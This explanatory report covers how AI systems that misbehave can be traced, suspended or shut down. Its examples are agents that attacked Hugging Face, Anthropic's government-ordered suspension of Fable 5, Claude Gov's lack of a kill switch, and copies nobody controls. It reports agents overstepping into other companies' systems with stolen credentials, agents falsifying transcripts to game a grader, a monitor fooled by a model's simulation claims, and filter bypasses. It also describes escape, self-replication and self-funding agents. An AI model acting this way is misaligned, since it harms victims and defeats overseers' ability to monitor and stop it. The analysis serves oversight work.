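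Blaming the wrong party could also do serious damage. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) predicts an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, nobody could rule out a Chinese developer, and a government that guessed wrong might have retaliated against an uninvolved country.

### Ways to trace an agent

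OpenAI and Hugging Face made the link by comparing indicators of compromise, which are traces an intruder leaves behind, such as internet addresses, account names and malicious files. Both companies had found the stolen credentials and the outside account in their investigations. Either trace alone might have been a coincidence, but together with the OpenAI server name they were strong evidence. If Hugging Face had circulated the server name on July 16, OpenAI might have recognised it several days sooner, though it isn't clear when Hugging Face first noticed it.

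Some organisations can see an attack from both the victim's side and the developer's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's work for victims as well as on what Google learns from Gemini. Most developers need victims to send them indicators, but most victims wouldn't know which developer to contact.

Indicators go out of date quickly when an agent keeps changing its address. Many are also weak evidence, because agents often work through services that anyone can use. OpenAI's agents used public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots, and finding an intruder on one of those sites does little to identify it. Even a good indicator generally identifies only a machine or an account, and somebody still has to work out which model was using it.

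Incident reports help because companies don't know what to look for until someone else describes it. Hugging Face's disclosure gave OpenAI something to compare with its own evidence, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search in which Anthropic found its first three intrusions. If Google had published what it knew in July, other customers of Irregular could have checked their own tests against it.

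But public reports are often thin or inconsistent. The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has two entries that appear to describe Meta's incident. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) counts the changes the model made to another company's systems as harm to property. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. AI wrote both summaries. Anyone using them to decide whether Meta should suspend the model would first have to find out which was right.

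The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. The work by Wijk and colleagues shows this can be done quickly. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, and they didn't examine how the company had handled the earlier warnings. An investigation like this also can't start until somebody knows which developer to investigate.

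Giving every agent its own credential or label could shorten the search, because a server could then record which agent had contacted it. OpenAI had given many of its test runs the same credential for the internal server, so the credential alone couldn't show which run had used it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs after the July 5 incident.

Identifiers are less useful against an agent that doesn't present its own. OpenAI's agents used real users' credentials on Hugging Face, so a check of those credentials would have led to the users. The OpenAI server name revealed whose agents they were, but an attacker who wanted to hide would try to remove such clues. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would help most with developers and customers who are willing to follow it. It could still narrow a search by making agents without identifiers more suspicious.

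The best evidence is usually in the logs of whoever runs the model, because these can connect an action with the account or test behind it. Hugging Face obtained part of this record by recovering some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face matched these logs with records from its own platform and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. A developer can also search its own logs for commands that a victim has seen.

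Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Providers that want victims to trace attacks quickly will need a way to let those victims past the filters.

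Logs can also be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. These agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automatic marker, and an agent trying to deceive human investigators might tamper with more. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but it would be safer to check an agent's transcript against logs the agent cannot change.

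Automated monitors can misread logs even when nobody has altered them. Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents and found that one type, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack. Claude had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

An open-weight model may have no provider with logs to search. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers partly to keep the stolen credentials and other evidence there. An attacker running the same model on private servers would get the same privacy. Investigators might identify the model from files left on a victim's machine, but its developer would have no record of the attack and no account to close.

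## Copies the developer can switch off, and copies it cannot

A developer that has identified a system as its own still has to reach the running copies. Whether Anthropic could do this was central to two disputes it had with the US government in 2026. In June, it cut off all users' access to its two newest models within hours of an order. That spring, it had told federal courts that it could not switch off the Claude models inside the Pentagon's classified systems.

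### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong filters and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also rents out Anthropic's models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem on June 11, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

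Officials spent hours the next morning trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but didn't describe it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

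Accounts differ on when the 90 minutes began. The Decoder counts them from the written order, while Axios and Herrera and Nolan place the deadline earlier in the day. Anthropic missed it either way, since it would have expired at 2:30 p.m. or at about 6:50 p.m. The time between the written order and the loss of access, a little over four and a half hours, is a better measure of the company's speed. The technical work may have taken less time, because the two sides were still talking. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the letter, realised that the models would have to go offline, and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

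The order barred only foreign nationals, but it covered those living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

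It could do this quickly because both models were hosted. Once the servers stopped accepting requests for Fable 5, every product built on the model lost it, whether or not Anthropic knew the product existed. Developers' automated work stopped partway through tasks, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

A developer can also cut off a single customer of a hosted model. Some weeks before the order, the government asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly did so.

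The suspension had to cover the cloud companies too. Anthropic announced on June 12 that it was disabling the models for all customers. On June 30 it promised to re-enable Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as soon as it could, so customers of all three must have lost access. Anthropic gave no separate times for the clouds. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any provider was still passing requests to the suspended models, which suggests that its lawyers didn't assume the cut-off was complete.

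Anthropic can suspend the versions of its models that it runs itself, but a cloud partner has to suspend the others. On Amazon's Bedrock service, only Amazon can reach the machines. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for a later model, lists one version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, and describes the version on Microsoft's Foundry service as hosted by Anthropic. In June the partners had little reason to refuse. Amazon had raised the alarm, and all three are American companies that were unlikely to help Anthropic's customers get around a federal order. A partner in a country hostile to the United States might have been slower to act.

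The June suspension is good evidence that a developer willing to obey can suspend a hosted model worldwide within hours. That could be fast enough to limit a serious attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about 13 hours to gain administrator access to its servers, so stopping them within the first five hours would have prevented some of the damage. But the June suspension came more than a day after Jassy's warning, and much of that time was spent arguing about whether it was necessary.

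### Was the alarm justified?

The government based its case on what the underlying model could do. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards, so bypassing them matters more than it would on a weaker model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. The official said the administration needed to make sure the government's own defences were ready before anyone released a model at that level. The government also ran its own tests after Amazon's warning.

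Officials had begun to doubt Anthropic's judgement before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was already pressing for emergency export controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had responded to Amazon's report by fixing the problem or pausing access.

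Anthropic objected to the evidence and to the process. It said the government had described the technique only verbally, and that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software need to ask. Anthropic also believed it had done what the government wanted before the release. It had worked with officials on testing the filters. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the launch.

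Both sides accepted that somebody would eventually find a way around the filters. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known this could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that no developer can prevent every bypass, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures.

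Later tests supported Anthropic on the narrow point. The company reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write such code too. Anthropic ran these tests itself while its most powerful models were offline, but cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration.

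Anthropic says it sets its filters to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It calls these extra blocks a safety margin, and says Amazon's technique got some of these requests past the filters but did not unlock the model's dangerous abilities. In thousands of hours of testing before the launch, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of those abilities.

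That doesn't fully answer the government, which had to decide within a day whether a small gap in the filters might lead to a larger one. A US official told Axios that experts at the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, later found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old filters were probably good enough to allow a few more days of discussion before a worldwide suspension.

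The effect of the suspension depends on who was right about the danger. If the problem was what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated, an attacker could have continued with another public model, including one from a Chinese company that an order to Anthropic could not affect. If the problem was the full hacking ability of Mythos 5 behind an imperfect filter, the suspension removed that ability from public reach for almost three weeks.

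### How the models came back

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release (InfoQ, 2026). Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14. After further repairs, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 on June 26 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

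The main fix was a new filter trained to recognise Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic also agreed to three conditions: to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

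Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and it is setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new bypasses. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft criteria are how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because other models could do the same. The government might have scored it differently, but both sides would have been using the same criteria.

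In other ways this was an easy stop. Neither model tried to avoid it. Anthropic only had to make its own and its partners' servers refuse requests, and didn't have to find copies that an agent had hidden. It kept the weights, and the order as Anthropic described it let American employees keep using both models inside the company. OpenAI's shutdown of the models behind the Hugging Face attack had to cover every version and took ten days.

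### Claude inside the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has had special versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement. Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors. The department and outside cloud companies then test how the model responds to realistic requests before anyone approves it for use.

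After that, Anthropic can't log in to the model, change it or shut it down. It also can't read what officials type. Claude Gov has software that scores requests for risk, but the software can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. The model doesn't update automatically. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the government and the cloud provider must approve before it goes into use.

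If Claude Gov began to misbehave, Anthropic probably wouldn't know unless the department told it. Anthropic could offer advice and a better model, or refuse to supply any more models, but none of this would stop the copy already running. The department's officials could stop that copy, but they would first have to notice the problem and judge it serious enough to do without the model.

These facts became public because of a separate dispute between Anthropic and the department. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a person deciding. The company had no technical way to enforce either rule. In late 2025 the department asked it to remove all restrictions and accept any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such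 weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was labeling the company a supply chain risk.

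Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, argued in a March 2 memo that the company might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a March 17 statement to the California court and called such interference reasonably likely. Michael had some grounds for concern. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

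Anthropic said in March and April that it had no back door into the department's systems and no remote kill switch. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, had asked whether and how the company could affect its models before or after delivering them. Anthropic replied in its April 22 filing that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified military networks, Newsday reports.

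The government then changed its argument. Michael's next statement, on March 24, no longer mentioned Anthropic shutting off access and dealt only with the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, training it before delivery to follow the company's moral views without the department's knowledge.

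### How the courts ruled

Hegseth had used two laws to apply the label, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found no dispute that Anthropic lacked access to its deployed models, and no good reason to think it would sabotage them. The law in question concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. As evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage, she noted that Michael had emailed the company the day after the formal decision to say a deal was "very close".

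The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court had pointed out in an earlier order in the same case, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the department depended on Anthropic for regular updates.

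The rulings concern different laws, so the second didn't overturn the first. The second ruling supports the department's restrictions on using Claude for military work, including by contractors. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges delayed the ruling's effect and that Anthropic said it was considering further review.

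Opinion outside the courts is also divided. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, criticises the later ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and creating uncertainty for contractors.

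The argument about poisoned updates is harder to dismiss than the one about a remote switch, because developers shape a model's behaviour before they deliver it to the customer. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody suggested that Anthropic had meant any harm, but testing might miss a fault that somebody had deliberately hidden. Lin acknowledged that many suppliers of military software could add unwanted functions undetected, but she argued that this applies to all of them and that the government had shown no particular reason to suspect Anthropic.

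### Why a customer may refuse the developer a switch

An army has reason to want software that its supplier can't turn off. If Anthropic could disable Claude remotely, a contract dispute could interrupt a military operation, and so might an enemy who broke into Anthropic. Secrecy is another reason, because a developer that watches a model closely enough to know when to stop it would also see classified requests. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

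Anthropic's June suspension probably strengthened this case for other customers. People who had used Fable 5 for three days lost it in one evening because of a dispute they had no part in. A hospital or a power company might respond by running its own copy of a model, or at least keeping a second supplier ready. Running its own copy would make it safer from an unnecessary stop, but the developer would find it harder to help if a stop became necessary.

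In March the government objected to a supplier that might switch off the government's model, and in June it ordered the same supplier to switch off everyone else's. These actions are less contradictory than they look, because in both cases the government wanted to make the decision itself. Leaving the decision to the government works as long as it wants the dangerous copy stopped, but gives no protection if the copy is the government's own and officials would rather keep using it.

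A developer could keep some control over an installed copy by technical means. It could issue a licence key that expires every month, so that the model stops unless the developer sends a new one. It could also secretly train the model to stop working when it sees a certain phrase. The department would probably reject the expiring key as another veto, and the secret phrase is the sort of hidden function it said it feared. A switch that the customer holds and rehearses using would be easier to accept, but the customer would still decide whether to use it.

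Customers can stop using a model quickly when they choose to. After Trump's announcement on February 27, the General Services Administration, which runs an AI service for other agencies, said it was suspending all Anthropic models immediately. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of War gave itself 180 days, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months while the department moved to a replacement. These agencies were changing suppliers. In an emergency, officials could presumably shut down the servers much faster, but that would also stop every task that relied on Claude.

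### Who can stop each copy

One model can run under several arrangements at the same time, as Claude does, and stopping it under one may leave copies running under another. The table compares four arrangements. In a private cloud, the customer controls the model on machines that it owns or rents for its own use. A bank could run Kimi K3 this way, since Moonshot has published the weights. If a developer licenses weights privately, the contract could require the customer to stop the model, but the customer would still have to do it.

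The times come from different kinds of events and are not forecasts. A cloud company can normally stop any machine it owns, even if the customer controls the software, so cloud companies appear in every row except the first.

| Where the copy runs | Who holds the weights | Who can suspend it | Who can shut it down | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 less than five hours after the written order. OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down all known versions of its July models. |
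| Cloud partner's servers, as on Bedrock | Cloud company, with the developer keeping its own copy | Cloud company, usually at the developer's request | Cloud company | Fable 5 was unavailable on three clouds during the June suspension, but Anthropic gave no separate times. |
| Customer's private cloud | Customer | Customer | Customer, or the cloud company if it owns the machines | Unknown. It depends on how soon one of them agrees to act. |
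| Isolated government network | Government, its contractor or its cloud provider | Government | Government, with its contractor or cloud provider | Unknown in an emergency. The Department of War allowed 180 days to remove Claude. |

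## Copies and rival systems that no order to the developer reaches

An uncontrolled copy is one that neither the developer nor any licensed customer, such as a cloud company, a bank or an army, can switch off. This can happen when the developer publishes the model's weights, someone steals them, or the system copies itself to new machines. Some programmers have also built agents whose passwords and keys no person holds. An order to the developer stops none of these, although the developer may still be able to help the people who can.

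### Published weights

Models most often leave their developers' control because the developers publish the weights. If a government ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, the company could delete the download page and close its hosted service. Customers of that service would lose access, and the weights would be harder for new users to find, but anyone who had already downloaded them could keep running them and post them elsewhere.

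Moonshot could also warn users about a fault and publish a corrected version. A hospital would probably install it, while a criminal who found the fault useful would keep the old one. Safeguards trained into the model offer little protection either, because anyone with the weights can remove them with further training.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures by how ready the technology is. Models that resist this kind of retraining get the lowest grade, which covers ideas without a working prototype. Limiting the release of weights and offering controlled access instead both get the highest grade, because neither faces a technical obstacle. A developer therefore loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights.

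### Theft and leaks

In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating.

The weights of a closed frontier model are harder to obtain, because the developer doesn't send them to hundreds of applicants. Barnett argues that governments should still plan for the possibility of theft. The July incident at OpenAI gives some reason to agree, because the agents there gained the sort of administrator access that a thief would want.

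After a theft, the developer can replace its credentials, call the police and sue anyone it can identify. It can also tell investigators how the model behaves, which may help them recognise a copy. Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to contain weights that had reached only a small group, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had passed them on.

One technical remedy would be to make the model run only on particular hardware, so a stolen file would be useless elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues give this idea their lowest grade too.

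### Systems that copy themselves

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that AI agents have copied themselves between machines in controlled tests. An agent doing this on its own initiative would face further barriers.

What a developer can do about an escaped agent depends on whether the model has escaped or only the agent's program, which is fairly small and can move without the much larger model. OpenAI's agents used a machine outside the company as a base for their attack on Hugging Face, but the models were still running on OpenAI's servers, so the agents stopped when OpenAI ended the runs.

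An agent that took its weights with it would no longer need the developer's servers. A program that left its weights behind might keep running by calling another company's model. The developer could cut off its own model but would need the other company's help to stop the program. A developer that reports an escape should therefore say whether the weights have left, because that determines who else has to act.

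Barnett points out that a system might copy itself, survive without people and spread widely without ever being capable of large-scale harm. If such a system were capable of causing a catastrophe, however, it could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down.

### Agents whose keys nobody holds

The owner of an ordinary agent can stop it by changing a password or closing an account. A few experimenters have deliberately given up that option by running the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The agent's passwords and keys are created there, and no person sees them.

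Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an early example, an agent with sole control of a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. Its makers couldn't post as the agent or spend its money, but they could still stop it by unplugging the single machine it ran on. It also relied on an outside company to run its language model, and that company could have refused its requests. As a precaution, the makers had set the system to reveal the account's password to them after seven days.

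Spore.fun, launched in December 2024, was more ambitious. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed its agents for several months. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and used the proceeds to rent computing power. If the token reached a market value of $500,000, the agent could create offspring. If the token didn't reach that value within a set period, the agent had to delete itself.

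The agents produced 13 offspring over four generations, but by May 18, 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The developers had kept a kill switch that could shut down any agent. The secure hardware protected the agents' keys, but the agents still depended on companies that could cut off their access. X, for example, could suspend the accounts they used to attract buyers.

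Similar software is now available to anyone. In February 2026, Conway Research launched the Automaton, an agent meant to support itself by trading, selling products and calling businesses, according to the newsletter *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026). The company advertises that the agent needs no human operator and stops existing if it can't pay its bills. But the Automaton's creator was buying servers for the agents to run on, so a person still owned the machines.

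Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, found that no agent was yet fully independent of people. They describe four levels of independence:

1. A person pays for the agent and can stop it by revoking its credentials.
2. The agent pays its own way but depends on one host, which can shut it down.
3. The agent moves between hosts and starts new copies faster than anyone removes them.
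4. The agent also changes its own methods when companies try to block it.

To reach the second level, an agent has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent that earned that much while running on that model would roughly break even, before paying for storage, tools and failed attempts.

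Renting a whole server with the eight GPUs that Kimi K3 needs would cost $4,032 a week at an assumed price of $3 per GPU per hour, about 20 times what the blogging agent earned. An agent can save money by buying answers from a company that runs the model for many customers, but that company can refuse to serve it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) notes that some services already sell the output of open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, so refusal may be difficult in practice.

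The best evidence that agents can't yet support themselves was published in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. In those tests, cited by Qu and colleagues, leading agents completed 2.5 percent of realistic freelance projects.

Running out of money may not stop such an agent permanently. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of design fiction about agents that outlive their owners, Hu and Fangting (2026) point out that a bankrupt agent on a blockchain is only frozen. Anyone who puts money in its wallet, even decades later, can start it again.

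### How fast copies spread, and how many a search would miss

The weights of the leading open models take up about 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits), according to Barnett. Moving them over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 2 hours 13 minutes. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take nearly three and a half hours. With a 10-gigabit connection, which is common in data centres, the times fall to about 13 and 21 minutes.

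These times are short compared with how long companies have taken to respond. OpenAI first moved to stop the test runs five and a half hours after its alert on July 19. A 1-gigabit connection could have carried two complete copies of a 1-terabyte model in that time.

A search has to find every copy of the system, because one remaining copy is enough to make more. If searchers find each copy independently with probability *p*, the probability of finding all *n* copies is *p* to the power *n*.

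| Chance of finding each copy | Chance of finding all 10 | Chance of finding all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

If searchers had a 95 percent chance of finding each copy, they would very probably miss at least one of 50. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all 50, they would need a 99.8 percent chance of finding each.

The formula assumes that finding one copy doesn't change the chance of finding another, but it often would. If all 50 copies were on one cloud company's servers and shared a payment account, searchers who found one could quickly find the rest, and the chance of finding them all might approach 95 percent. If each copy has a 95 percent chance of being found, searchers will still miss an average of 2.5 out of 50, whether or not the copies are linked. Links affect whether the misses are spread over many attempts to find all 50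 or concentrated in a few attempts that miss many copies.

The number of copies may also grow during the search. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race between how fast an agent starts new copies and how fast others remove them. If the agent starts three a day and searchers remove two, there will be 30 more copies after 30 days, even though the searchers have removed 60.

Even if a search found every copy, that would be hard to prove, because an inspector can't check a disk that nobody has disclosed. Tamper-proof records of every copy made during training would help, but Barnett warns that someone might still extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which recovers data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider because it has the chips.

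If two rival countries agree to delete a dangerous model, neither can prove that it has done so, even if both have. Each then has a reason to suspect the other and keep a copy. Barnett therefore wants governments, once such a model exists, to at least monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for attempts to take the weights elsewhere.

### Two older programs that their authors couldn't recall

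On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. A design mistake made it keep copying itself onto machines it had already infected, until they were too slow to use. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network.

Morris tried to stop the worm by asking a friend to send out anonymous instructions for dealing with it, but the network was so disrupted that the message reached few people in time. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and worked out fixes, which administrators then installed on their own machines. A court convicted Morris long after the worm had gone.

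A newer example is Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the public blockchain Ethereum that mixes different people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2020 its developers gave up their ability to change the main programs. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in August 2022, after North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder money. Prosecutors in the Netherlands and the United States charged developers.

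The programs kept running because thousands of computers around the world each keep a copy of Ethereum and carry out its instructions. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed the Treasury to block property, and the court held that code nobody can own or change isn't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The sanctions had some effect while they lasted. The main website went offline, a company that issues digital dollars froze those held at the listed addresses, and use of the service fell sharply. Hu and Fangting expect authorities to treat ownerless agents similarly, by getting websites and payment companies to refuse them service. They also recall that Ethereum's users stopped a program that had gone wrong, called The DAO, in 2016, but only by making a disputed change to the entire network. A program like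 this can be stopped if enough people are willing to disrupt everything else on the same network.

Unlike both of these programs, large AI models need expensive hardware. Morris's worm ran on ordinary university computers at their owners' expense. Ethereum's programs are small enough that thousands of computers can each run all of them. A server that can run Kimi K3 costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and somebody has to house it and pay for its electricity. A blockchain can preserve an agent's wallet indefinitely, but the model still has to run on someone's chips, and the authorities may be able to find that person.

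This advantage will probably shrink. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold every year. Even the lowest estimate would mean a 27-fold reduction in three years. Models that take less computing power to train are often smaller and cheaper to run, so if a copy needs a costly server today, an equally capable model may later run on much cheaper equipment.

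### If another developer supplies the same thing

A common objection to stopping one company's model is that another company will soon offer an equivalent. The strength of this objection depends on why the model is being stopped. When OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, it stopped a particular group of agents that held stolen credentials. Similar models elsewhere didn't make that less useful.

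The objection is stronger when people are misusing a model, because they can switch to another. For example, several weaker models could still find the flaws in Amazon's demonstration while Fable 5 was offline.

Withdrawing a model that has abilities no other model yet has can keep those abilities from the public for a time. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Suppose the gap is six months and a developer withdraws its model two months after release. The public would then be without those abilities for about four months, or less if another closed model caught up sooner. Four months could be long enough to repair a good deal of vulnerable software, but it is probably too short for researchers to work out how to make very capable models reliably safe.

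People who want a leading company to shut down voluntarily argue that this calculation leaves out how others would react. A company that gave up billions of dollars because it considered its product too dangerous would be hard to ignore. Several developers have suggested that they might prefer to go more slowly but can't while their rivals continue at full speed. If one of them stopped, the others would find it harder to use that excuse, and governments might take the danger more seriously.

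Rivals might take the developer's customers. Outsiders could suspect that the developer was hiding financial trouble, particularly if it was small or already behind. If the most cautious developer left the industry, only less cautious companies would remain, and its safety researchers might lose their funding and access to the newest models.

The events of 2026 don't show whether a voluntary withdrawal would influence rivals. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under an order it disputed, so nobody could have taken the withdrawal as a warning from the developer. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a successful product. A voluntary withdrawal would probably have the most influence if a leading company made it and provided evidence that rivals could check against their own models.

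### Cutting off chips, connections and money

The owner of a machine running an uncontrolled copy can usually turn the machine off without knowing anything about the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't prevent this. Nous Research's machine, for example, could still be unplugged. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold most AI chips, measured by performance. A small number of companies could therefore act against any copy that needed a lot of computing power.

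Governments would first have to find a copy before they could shut it down. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing. Cloud companies would have to monitor their customers more closely, and a false alarm could cut off a legitimate business. This monitoring would also miss a privately owned server in an office, or one in a country that didn't want to cooperate. Barnett proposes selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and renting them computing power over the internet instead. The chips would then stay in places that governments can track, but universities and small companies would depend more heavily on the big cloud providers.

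Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for chips that work only with a valid authorisation. If authorisations expired regularly, the authorities might be able to stop a server without finding it, by refusing to renew its authorisation.

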